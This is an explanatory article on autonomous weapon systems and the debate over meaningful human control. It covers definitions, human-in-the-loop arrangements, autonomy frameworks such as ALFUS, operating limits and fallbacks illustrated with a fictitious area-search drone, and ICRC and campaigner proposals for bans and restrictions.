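# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and the conditional autonomy of unmanned systems

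## What autonomous weapons are and what human control means

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages (uses force against) targets without a human carrying out those steps. Armed forces already own such weapons. Most are defensive, such as guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship or launchers that protect a tank from incoming rockets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who is watching and can step in.

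That practice is a form of conditional autonomy. The weapon may act without human action, but only within set limits, such as on the type of target, the area and the length of time. The ICRC sees armed forces loosening those limits. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *ΟΗΕ* (2026), relayed reports that Russia and Ukraine are testing fleets of autonomous drones in their war. Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Anews reported after the treaty's November 2026 review conference that they still disagree on whether new rules should be legally binding. Much of the argument concerns meaningful human control, the demand that people understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to direct it and answer for it. The degree of understanding and influence this requires is disputed.

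### A definition by function

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound, radio signals or other features of the surroundings. Software compares the readings with a stored target profile, such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. "Select" is shorthand for this match. The ICRC maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch the attack, although some proponents of these weapons describe the system as making a decision.

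Other official definitions are similar. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 also defines autonomous weapons by whether they can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation. The Congressional Research Service, in *Defense Primer* (2026), notes that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role and not by their technical sophistication. The CCW's group of governmental experts, in its *Rolling text* (2025), listed three functions (identify, select and engage), and the description that experts from 128 countries agreed in September 2026 names the same three, as InfoCom reported. Under the 2025 draft, a weapon still fits the description even if a human set the parameters of the target, and even if it only destroys objects or causes injury. The second provision responded to a dispute over the word "lethal", which many delegations wanted to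 drop. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, they argued that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic of it.

On such a test the shape of the vehicle settles nothing. An unmanned system is any powered vehicle or machine with no human aboard, armed or not, and plenty of them are not autonomous weapons. A drone that flies its own route but fires only on command falls outside the ICRC's definition, as does a missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen. A landmine, which has no vehicle at all, falls inside it: a person buries it, and the weight of whoever steps on it sets it off. (The US directive leaves mines out of its scope, so the border is not the same everywhere.)

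Whether a weapon is autonomous does not depend on whether it uses artificial intelligence. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the ICRC observed that existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple, rule-based software. An AI program that recommends targets to a headquarters, however advanced, is a decision aid and not a weapon. The same report cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the attack to an operator. Those counts are old, and a software upgrade could turn a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

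### Three systems compared

The British Reaper is a remotely piloted drone. It may hold its course by itself, but its crew on the ground looks for the target, establishes that it is a legitimate military objective and gives the command to release a missile or bomb. The British government told Parliament in 2012 that Reaper "is not an autonomous system" and that every use of its weapons depends on the crew's commands (Article 36, *Killer Robots*, 2013). The ICRC calls this arrangement shared control, because the machine can handle flight and navigation while people control the targeting.

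Phalanx is a close-in gun that defends warships against missiles. Once a crew member switches it to automatic mode, it repeatedly detects and tracks objects flying towards the ship and fires at those that match the profile of a threat. The crew watches and can shut it down. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, regard such defences as raising few legal or ethical problems because they repeat a small set of defined actions, in uncluttered surroundings where the risk to civilians is very low, and under constant monitoring.

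The Harpy NG is a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone. A commander marks an area on a map, specifies a class of target by the radio signal its radar emits, and launches the munition, which patrols the area for several hours. If its receiver picks up a matching signal, it flies to the source and explodes without anyone approving that particular target.

| System | Target | Moment | Place |
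|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper drone | The crew chooses it | The crew chooses it | The crew chooses it |
| Phalanx gun | Any object that matches the profile of a threat | The match sets it, while the crew leaves automatic mode on | Within the gun's range of the ship |
| Harpy NG munition | Any radar that matches the stored signature | The match sets it, at some point in hours of flight | The commander sets the box; the radar's position sets the spot |

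The gun and the munition have the same kind of trigger, but the person who activates the gun knows more in advance about what will set it off. In the minutes of an attack, very little except an incoming missile will match the gun's profile close to a warship. A munition patrols an area for hours, and much more can change in that time. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the conditions that justified the launch can lapse if civilians enter the area. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) reported a related observation by the analyst Paul Scharre that few countries had chosen to deploy weapons like the Harpy, although the technology was fairly accessible.

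### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, processes and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, while with a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. So if the operator does nothing because he is distracted, unsure or out of contact, the weapon holds fire in the first arrangement and shoots in the second.

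Reaper has a human in the loop. So do the sentry guns that some countries have placed on borders, which pick out people automatically but need an operator's authorisation to fire. The US directive also includes "fire and forget" missiles in this category, because a human has selected the target even though the missile guides itself to it. Phalanx in automatic mode has a human on the loop. A weapon that selects and engages targets with no operator able to halt it is usually described as having a human "out of the loop".

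Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a finer scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, the program picks one target and a human must approve it. At the fourth, the program attacks unless a human aborts. At the fifth, the program works from goals that people set before the launch, with no further human involvement. Choosing among several targets at the second level is a different task from approving one at the third, though the difference is easy to overlook because a human is in the loop at both.

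According to the ICRC, an operator on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link. An operator who has three seconds to intervene and no view of the target area has very little control, despite being formally on the loop.

### The three rules of war at issue

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, determines what the human has to judge. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons, and the debate focuses on three of its rules.

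Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops can be a lawful target while it carries them, but not once it is back in ordinary service. The ICRC used this example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to argue for limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank's status is far less likely to change between the weapon's activation and its strike.

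Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A radar gives off the same signal on an empty headland as beside a crowded hospital, but an attack that is lawful on the headland may be unlawful beside the hospital. A commander who does not know which radar the munition will find has difficulty weighing the civilian harm against the military advantage.

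Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to protect civilians. For example, a drone crew about to destroy a bridge sees a school bus drive onto it and waits until the bus has crossed. If nobody can recall the weapon, its users have to take precautions before launch by choosing a smaller area, a shorter time or a narrower class of target.

The ICRC concludes from these rules that an attack starts when a human activates the weapon. The commander must therefore assess at that moment every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period of operation, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC concedes that lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack and when an attack begins. The definition affects whether one human judgement at the start can cover a munition's whole flight or each strike needs its own.

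### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law and policy, put the phrase "meaningful human control" into circulation in April 2013 in response to the British government. A minister had just told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note stated that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data, provided someone could show that its controlling system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. Article 36 objected that those principles require a person's moral judgement rather than better software. It specified "meaningful" control because a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so the minister's promise excluded very little.

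Article 36 set out some requirements for human control to be "meaningful". The people responsible for an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why an object has been proposed as a target, and the likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each individual attack, which may include several target objects but not a series of attacks that each need fresh thought. Thomas Nash, a director of Article 36, repeated the demand for control over "every individual attack" in IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*, a report on the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

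The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than these requirements. At a CCW meeting in May 2014, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it. That year UNIDIR, which credits Article 36 with coining the term, gave several reasons for its appeal. People without technical knowledge could use it, it fitted existing law, and it allowed for ethical considerations. It also named an aim that governments might share, so they did not have to predict how the technology would develop. UNIDIR added that the lack of a definition need not rule the term out, since treaties also use terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them.

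Speakers soon dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and UNIDIR found that it could then mean control over a weapon system, over its targeting functions or over each attack. The word "control" was also vague. Some took it to mean that an operator makes every critical decision. Others thought that good design could provide control without a human in the loop for each attack, as long as the weapon worked reliably and predictably. Six years later, Amoroso and Tamburrini found that the content of the requirement was still far from settled.

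### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system performs its task without failure under stated conditions. Engineers can express it as a rate, such as 99 percent for a munition that homes on the right signal in 99 of 100 trials. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do, and with what effect, in a particular situation. A weapon can be highly reliable but not very predictable.

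The ICRC gives the example of an anti-radar loitering munition, which may work every time, detecting a radar of the right type, flying to it and exploding. Its users may understand the mechanism perfectly, which the ICRC calls predictability in the narrow sense, but they still do not know which radar it will hit, when or where, or whether civilians live nearby. The weapon is therefore highly unpredictable in the broad sense, which concerns whether users can foresee the outcome. Lowering its failure rate does not make the outcome easier to foresee, because the uncertainty comes from the surroundings rather than from malfunctions. A system may also break down often even though people understand its behaviour and likely effects well.

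Machine learning can take away the narrow kind of predictability too, because users often cannot tell how such software reaches its output. Even for the simplest weapon, both kinds of predictability depend on the task and the surroundings. A system that behaves predictably at sea may not do so with the same software in a city, where there are many more objects and signals.

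## How autonomy is made to depend on the task, the surroundings and reliability

A weapon's predictability depends on its task and its surroundings, so a permission for it to act alone has to specify both. The U.S. Army's (2016) draft *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy* defines autonomy in these terms, as the degree to which people let a system work independently on a particular task in specified surroundings. The same machine can therefore have a great deal of autonomy for one job and none for another. The glossary adds that the level of autonomy can vary with the mission, the risk people will accept and how closely soldiers and machine work together. The Army marked the document as a pre-decisional draft, so it shows planners' thinking in September 2016 and doesn't establish what soldiers must do today.

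### A drone that searches for 20 minutes

Suppose an army expects enemy armour to cross a dry plain. A commander marks a rectangle of four kilometres by three on the map and sends an armed drone to search it for 20 minutes. The drone may strike any tank or armoured troop carrier it finds there. It has a camera, a heat sensor and two small missiles, and its software compares the sensor readings with stored profiles of armoured vehicles. An operator at a ground station watches the video over a radio link and can stop an attack, which puts a human on the loop. At launch the air is clear, the link works, the farms on the plain are empty, and the only other vehicles are two abandoned lorries. (The drone and all its figures are fictitious.)

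The commander has to decide whether these conditions justify letting the drone strike without approval, and which changes would end that permission. Engineers have proposed several ways to describe the conditions.

### Scales with one dimension

The oldest approach grades a system by how much it does without a person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how an operator's control of remotely operated undersea vehicles changes with the degree of automation. Engineers later made much use of a ten-level scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At the first level, a person does everything without help from a computer. At the second, the computer offers a full set of alternatives, and at higher levels it does more of the choosing and acting. The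 five-level scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted from Noel Sharkey grades weapons in the same way.

On Sharkey's scale, the area-search drone is at the fourth level because it attacks unless a human aborts. It would be at the same level over a crowded city. The level describes how the operator and machine divide the work, but not what makes that division safe or reckless. Sheridan and Verplank considered more than the scale suggests, including the demands of each task, such as searching the seabed or recovering an object.

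### The three axes of ALFUS

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops in 2003 to find a better way to describe autonomy. Engineers from the armed services, civilian agencies and contractors took part, many of them connected with the Army's Future Combat Systems programme. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the result of 17 workshops. The group had set out to define levels of autonomy, but renamed its central idea "contextual autonomous capability".

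ALFUS scores a system on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from humans. Independence alone would not be enough, because a washing machine needs no human interaction during a wash cycle and would score near the top. Huang and colleagues observe that nobody considers a washing machine highly autonomous. Its task never varies, and its surroundings are limited to the inside of the drum.

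Mission complexity rises with tight deadlines, demands for precision, the number of units that must cooperate, rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire) and the presence of an enemy. It also rises when information is scarce or events are hard to predict. The metrics include the number of subtasks, how many decisions depend on one another and how much of the mission the system can perform without a prior plan. A large team usually has a more complex mission than a single vehicle, but Huang and colleagues give identifying one person in a large city as an exception. Working alone lowers the area-search drone's complexity score, while the time limit, the rules of engagement and an enemy who hides raise it.

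Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, light, buildings, the density and movement of objects, and electromagnetic interference. Satellite navigation and markers on the ground reduce it. For movement, the group proposed a simple formula:

environmental complexity = number of possible moves ÷ number of correct moves

In the middle of a flat, empty field, every move is correct, so the ratio of possible moves to correct ones is 1. At a junction with eight exits, two of which lead towards the robot's goal, the ratio is 4. If no move is correct, it is infinite. The ratio does not measure how hard a path is to travel. A railway and a tunnel through rubble may each offer one correct path, but the tunnel is much harder to get through. The group therefore added a grade of difficulty, along with measures of how fast the surroundings change and how well the system can tell objects apart. Conditions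 also interact. Clay may carry a light vehicle easily until hard rain makes even simple manoeuvres almost impossible.

For an armed drone, telling objects apart matters more than finding a path. Nearly every move over the plain is correct, so the formula would give a value close to 1 even if the plain were full of farm vehicles that look like troop carriers.

Human independence is the axis closest to the older scales. It covers the share of mission time the operator spends interacting with the system, the share of the plan that people wrote in advance, the operator's workload, and whether the operator steers the machine directly or only assigns it a mission. A rough scale in ALFUS runs from 0, remote control, to 10, where human interaction approaches zero. Around level 1, a person decides, supplies waypoints and interacts for 66 to 95 percent of the time. Around level 4, a person approves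 decisions and interacts for 36 to 65 percent of the time. Around level 7, the system informs people, who set strategic goals and interact for 6 to 35 percent of the time.

For weapons, these descriptions can imply different levels of autonomy. If the drone's operator had to approve each strike but spent only two minutes out of 20 on the task, the approval would suggest level 4 and the 10 percent of time would suggest level 7. An approval that takes five seconds hardly changes the time ratio, but it may be the most important part of the flight under the law of war.

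### How metric scores become axis scores

To score a mission, evaluators break it into subtasks and keep dividing those until they reach basic skills. They score each of the lowest subtasks on every metric that applies and take a weighted average of the scores. They then use these averages to score the next level up, and repeat this until each axis has a score for the whole mission.

Huang and colleagues work through one step for a reconnaissance mission. The subtask is to move to a position at a safe distance. It scores 6 on one metric of mission complexity, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2:

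(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

In the example, the weighted sum is divided by the number of metrics, 2. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the total of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. With the example's method, two scores of 10 would produce an 11 on a scale that ends at 10. The group did not decide whether weights should add up to a fixed total. It recommended that for now evaluators use only a weight of one, or zero for a metric that is irrelevant.

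Averaging can also hide a critical weakness. If a system scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactical behaviour, the average is 5, but a machine that perceives poorly cannot carry out sophisticated tactics. Huang and colleagues recommend taking the lower score in such cases. The same reasoning applies widely to weapons, since excellent navigation does not make up for often mistaking tractors for tanks.

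The group was even more sceptical about merging the three axes into one number. Systems that score 5-5-5, 2-5-8 and 7-2-6 for mission, environment and independence all total 15. The second performs a simple mission with little supervision, while the third performs a demanding mission in easy surroundings. Huang and colleagues report a general consensus that the single index is oversimplified, and they greyed it out in their diagram, but they did not rule out that it might help designers weigh one axis against another.

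Keeping the scores separate makes it possible to compare what a mission requires with what a system can do. The group proposed that risk grows with the gap between the two on any axis, and that some risk may remain even without a gap. They imagined a database of missions that planners could use to pick a machine whose capabilities match the situation. This was not yet practical in 2007, because several scales were still "to be defined", the workshops could not agree whether mission and environment were fully separate, and evaluators' choices of metrics and weights could change a score. ALFUS is more useful for listing the conditions that a permission should include than for measuring when to give it.

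### The Defense Science Board's attack on levels

Five years later, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, urged the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), followed a review of many studies of levels that the department had paid for. The board judged the levels counterproductive because they directed attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator.

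Its main argument is that a system performs several functions at once during a mission, and people and computers can divide the work of each function differently. The area-search drone flies its route without help, its software flags vehicles for the operator, and its attacks proceed unless the operator objects. It is therefore at several levels of autonomy at the same time, and the division of work may change a minute later. A label such as "level 4 drone" is misleading because it implies that the whole vehicle stays at one level from take-off to landing.

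The Defense Science Board also thought that developers had misread Sheridan. He had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given moment, but developers treated it as a series of levels that machines should advance through. The board linked this misreading to brittle designs, which work well in the situations that designers expected but fail abruptly in others. Forces then had to add staff to compensate.

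The board instead recommended examining every design from three perspectives. The first is the user's role, since a vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander need different things from automation. The second is the phase of the mission. The third is a set of trade-offs that designers often make without noticing, such as gaining precision in familiar situations but losing resilience in new ones.

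Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, still find some use for levels of automation. An experimental paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (1999), describes how designers had traditionally given each task wholly to the person or the machine. Intermediate levels offered a way to keep operators involved and aware of what was going on. Some statistical support comes from a meta-analysis in which a higher degree of automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the automation worked as intended. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* against Jamieson and Skraaning, who questioned in 2019 whether such findings apply to complex real-world settings, and the point remains in dispute.

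Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* treats the level of automation as one design choice, alongside which functions to automate and when. This answers much of the board's complaint. "During the search phase, the drone may strike unless the operator stops it" describes a mission better than "the drone is at level 4", and is precise enough to write into an order. But EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* recounts the criticism that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. An order for the drone would have to name that person separately.

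### Reliability as a third condition

The conditions so far cover the task and the surroundings, but not how well the system must perform before it may act alone. Huang and colleagues left tolerances and safety margins to the goals of each mission, and discussed performance as a possible "hidden" fourth axis. Conditional autonomy needs an actual threshold, and a single one for the whole system is not enough. The U.S. Air Force, in a paper on autonomous systems, says one challenge of automation is matching people's trust to a system's reliability in different circumstances. It considers perfect performance across all functions unlikely in the foreseeable future.

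A commander's staff could set the threshold as follows. They pair each task with each kind of surroundings and define what counts as a failure. They then decide how often they would tolerate that failure, given the harm it would do. Testers estimate how often it occurs in that pairing, and the system may act alone only if the evidence shows a rate at or below the tolerated one. For the fictitious drone, the result might look like this:

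| Task | Surroundings | Failure | Tolerated rate | Rate in trials | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the search pattern | Empty plain | Crash | 1 flight in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | Alone |
| Fly the search pattern | Inhabited farmland | Crash | 1 flight in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Operator supervises the flight throughout |
| Strike armoured vehicles | Empty plain | Strike on another object | 1 flight in 400 | 1 in 500 | Alone, with operator able to stop it |
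| Strike armoured vehicles | Inhabited farmland | Strike on another object | 1 flight in 400 | 1 in 25 | Operator approves each strike |

In the first two rows the drone crashes equally often, but the staff tolerate crashes less where people live because they do more harm there. In the last two rows the tolerance is the same and the performance changes. Suppose the software mistakes one in every 1,000 ordinary vehicles for armour. With two lorries on the empty plain, the chance of at least one mistake per flight is about 1 in 500. With 40 vehicles on the farmland, it is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4 percent (1 in 25). To stay within the tolerated rate there, the software would have to improve to about one mistake per 16,000 vehicles.

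That calculation favours the software because it assumes that every vehicle has the same, independent chance of error. Reliability on farmland could depend on which tractors the farmers use. If one make looks like a troop carrier from above, the software will tend to misread every tractor of that make, and 20 of them could be out during a harvest.

The tolerated rates come from human judgement about harm and do not replace the rule of proportionality, which can forbid an attack even if the drone recognises the tank perfectly. The rates in the trials column are estimates, so a cautious staff would use the highest rate consistent with the trial results. People disagree about how many trials this requires and whether the results carry over to a battlefield.

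### Passing control back and forth

If a system may act autonomously only under certain conditions, someone or something must respond when those conditions change. In adjustable autonomy, control of a function passes between human and machine during the mission. The Defense Science Board's view of mission phases allows for this because people and computers may divide the work differently as the environment becomes more complex or the time to respond shrinks. ALFUS similarly distinguishes a system's nominal level, which describes it in general, from its level at a particular instant. If the drone's operator expects to intervene for two minutes of a 20-minute flight but a crowd on the road makes her intervene for eight, her share of the flight time rises from 10 to 40 percent, and the flight moves from the band around level 7 to the band around level 4.

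The transfer can start in several ways. An operator may take over after seeing something in the video, or the system may return a decision to the operator when a sensor reading passes a set limit. The commander may also fix the transfer in advance, so that the drone flies to an area alone but needs approval for strikes in the northern half of that area. The U.S. Army's draft strategy describes this kind of arrangement for a "robotic wingman", an unmanned vehicle that accompanies crewed combat vehicles. Commanders would control it more or less directly depending on the risk, the complexity of the task and the need for human control over the use of weapons.

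Some evidence for the approach comes from outside the military. A review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined adaptive automation, in which the division of work between operators and machines changes with conditions. The reviewers found that it improved performance and helped operators understand the automation, notice failures and recover from them, but cautioned that research on failures and recovery was limited. The setting also differs from combat, since a nuclear control room has trained staff on site, wired instruments and no enemy.

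The most familiar comparison is with private cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers calls level 3 of its scheme "conditional automation". The car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver must take over when the car signals. The human-factors researcher David Kaber has argued that level 3 should involve more human interaction than the society's definition provides for. According to EE World, he meant navigating, watching the surroundings, monitoring the system and intervening.

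A level 3 car and the area-search drone both act alone within limits and need a person to take over outside them. But the driver can look out of the window, while the drone's operator sees only what a camera sends over a radio link. If nobody responds, the car can usually slow down and stop, but a drone in the air still has to go somewhere. An enemy also has reason to create conditions in which the drone will fail, which other motorists do not generally try to do to the car. Both systems also face what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely the person overseeing it is to be ready to take over.

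### Operating limits and fallbacks

To turn a general permission into something a machine can apply, engineers must express each condition as a measurement and attach an action to it. The conditions are the operating limits, and the actions are the fallbacks. For the area-search drone they might be these:

| Operating limit | What the drone measures | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Only tanks and armoured troop carriers | Match between sensor readings and stored profiles | Hold fire, send the image to the operator |
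| Only inside the marked rectangle | Position from satellite navigation, checked against motion sensors | Hold fire, turn back into the rectangle |
| No longer than 20 minutes | Onboard clock | Lock the weapons, return |
| Clear view in both camera and heat sensor | Contrast of the images | Hold fire, seek a clearer view, return after three minutes without one |
| Signal from the operator at least every five seconds | Time since the last signal | Hold fire, circle for two minutes, then return |
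| No more than two other vehicles or people within 200 metres of the target | Count of warm or moving objects outside the profile | Hold fire, request the operator's decision |

The terminology volume of *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008) describes what a system may do when it can no longer continue its original mission. It may plan an alternative, or it may hover or stop until an operator gives new instructions. Constraints or mission requirements may also oblige it to continue in a degraded condition. For weapons, continuing in that condition is the dangerous option, because a drone that has lost a sensor would keep attacking with less information than the commander assumed at launch.

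An off switch is not always available. Huang defines an emergency stop as a command that cuts power to all moving parts and overrides every other control, but notes that an aircraft may be able to use one only on the ground. In flight it needs a procedure designed for the emergency, such as returning to base after a lost signal. In 2012 the Defense Science Board counted returning to base in this way among the proven functions that forces were not fully using.

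Fallbacks can fail too, so they need backups. The drone cannot request a decision over a broken link, so it must hold fire and go home if no answer arrives. If the enemy is jamming the satellite signal, it needs another way to navigate home. Designers must also specify which limit takes priority when the drone passes two at once. The safest rule for civilians is to stop an attack if any limit is breached. But if every patch of haze makes the drone hold fire, the armoured column may get across the plain, and commanders will be tempted to loosen the limits.

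### Four changes on the plain

Six minutes into the flight, the enemy lights smoke pots. The camera image loses contrast and the drone holds fire. This is the easiest change to handle, because the smoke's effect on the camera shows in the camera's own images. Dust building up slowly on the lens would be harder to detect, since each image would look almost the same as the one before.

At minute nine the enemy starts jamming. The drone can detect the loss of the operator's signal, and after five seconds it holds fire. But an enemy may also transmit false navigation signals that make the drone appear to be inside the rectangle, and so within its area limit, when it has drifted outside. Only comparing these signals with readings from another instrument, such as the motion sensors, could reveal the error.

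Suppose instead that the link still works and 30 tractors drive onto the plain, pulling trailers full of refugees. The drone's sensors register warm engines and moving metal. If the software classes the tractors correctly, the count of other objects near any tank will pass the limit and the operator will receive a request. If it mistakes a tractor for a troop carrier, the profile match will appear to confirm a lawful target. The drone does not detect refugees in either case. Its limit on nearby objects is a proxy for whether civilians are present, which no sensor measures. A person watching the video might recognise families and mattresses, and an officer who had heard that morning about an evacuation would know what to look for.

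The refugees also change the system's reliability, although its software is the same as at launch. The staff allowed strikes without prior consent on a plain with two lorries on it. With 30 tractors there, the evidence for the empty plain no longer applies, and the situation is much closer to the inhabited farmland in the earlier table, where the operator has to approve each strike. Someone has to notice this change, and the drone can help by counting vehicles, but only if its designers included that count as a limit.

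In the last case, local commanders agree a ceasefire that takes effect at minute 12. The tank has not moved, the air is clear and no civilian is nearby, so every reading is still within its limit, but the drone no longer has permission to attack. Better sensors would not help, because the change is an agreement between people. Nor would they help if a friendly patrol received a new route across the plain, or if headquarters learned that the enemy crews intended to surrender. Such news can reach the drone only if someone at headquarters remembers that it is in the air and informs the operator, who must then send a recall over a working link.

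If jamming has already cut the link at minute nine, the outcome depends on the fallback that the commander accepted before launch. A drone that continues its mission without a signal could attack for eight minutes after the ceasefire begins, until the clock runs out. One that holds fire after five seconds without a signal would not attack at all. It still has no information about the ceasefire, but the age of the last signal roughly indicates how out of date its orders might be. The enemy can exploit this fallback by jamming the drone to stop it from firing when there is no ceasefire.

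## The case for fixed limits and human control over each attack

In the example of the area-search drone, the commander set every operating limit and could have set looser ones. Supporters of a new treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and place limits on the rest that no army could relax on its own. The ICRC, Article 36, the campaign Stop Killer Robots and most governments hold this view. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. A workshop report from the RCRC Conference (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, notes that some states consider existing law sufficient.

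### From the law of war to limits on weapons

The ICRC argues that commanders and soldiers must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so IHL takes effect only through what people decide and do, and some rules, such as the duty of precaution, apply explicitly to them. A munition has no legal duties and cannot be tried in court. Software may do technical work for commanders and soldiers, but they remain answerable for deciding whether that work is good enough.

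*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, describes three difficulties that autonomous weapons pose for the judgements the law requires. The "numbers" challenge is that a weapon works with sensor readings and thresholds, while proportionality requires comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, which have no common unit. The "context" challenge is that a lawful target can lose that status, as when an army returns a bus it had borrowed. The "predictability" challenge is that people can limit a weapon's effects only if they can foresee them.

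The user of an autonomous weapon does not know the exact target, time or place of a strike, so they have to judge every possible strike when they activate it. They can do this only if the possible strikes are few and foreseeable. In an ICRC example close to the case of the drone on the plain, an attack is indiscriminate if a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. On this reading, a commander who had heard that morning about refugees on tractors would break the law by launching the drone, even if it never hit a tractor.

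Therefore, nobody can lawfully use an autonomous weapon with unforeseeable effects, and other autonomous weapons need limits tight enough to make their effects foreseeable. The ICRC treats each engagement of a target as a separate attack, but one person can judge several attacks in advance, so nobody has to approve every shot.

### Two bans and four restrictions

The first of the ICRC's proposed bans covers weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using one to firing blind. It is most concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation, and about complex swarms, whose joint behaviour people can predict only as probabilities. The ICRC would also forbid using an otherwise acceptable weapon when the user cannot foresee its effects. Users would have to know how the sensors work and what might mislead them,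 though they would not have to be programmers. Similarly, someone who fires a laser-guided munition has to know that smoke can defeat the guidance.

The other ban covers weapons that target people directly. The ICRC's legal reason is that a person's status can change within seconds. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but there is no single agreed sign of surrender. Some states regard a white flag as surrender and others only as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. Someone who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but someone who steals them to help the enemy does not. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable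 to recognise surrender could leave no survivors, and so might violate the rule against denying quarter.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends a combination of four restrictions. The table applies them to the fictional drone at launch, when the farms were empty and two abandoned lorries stood on the plain.

| Restriction | The drone on the plain |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | Complies, because it may strike only tanks and armoured troop carriers |
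| Limits on duration, area and scale | Has limits of 20 minutes, 12 square kilometres and two missiles, but the proposal gives no figures to compare them with |
| Only situations without civilians or civilian objects | Fails on a strict reading, because farmhouses and lorries are civilian objects |
| Effective supervision, with time and means to intervene and deactivate | Complies while the radio link works and the operator can follow events |

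The third restriction is the strictest. The drone's own limits allowed a strike when two other vehicles or people were within 200 metres of the target, and the proposal would rule that out if they were civilian. A treaty would have to settle details such as whether an empty lorry counts. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes the recommendations as guidance on where to draw the boundaries and leaves the details to states.

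The campaigners agree with this structure but want more. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), a response to a draft by the CCW's expert group, calls for a ban on any system that does not allow meaningful human control. It supports a cap on the number of engagements and cautions against treating an off switch or self-destruct mechanism as a solution in itself. Stop Killer Robots objects that the draft, as it stood in August 2026, had no ban on weapons that target people. The campaign also worries that talks focused on compliance with existing law play down the broader importance of human control.

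### The argument from human dignity

The legal argument depends on whether people can foresee a weapon's effects and on how well the weapon can distinguish who is protected. Supporters of a ban also make a moral argument, which would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. In a joint appeal in 2023, the UN and the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that machines should not cross (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

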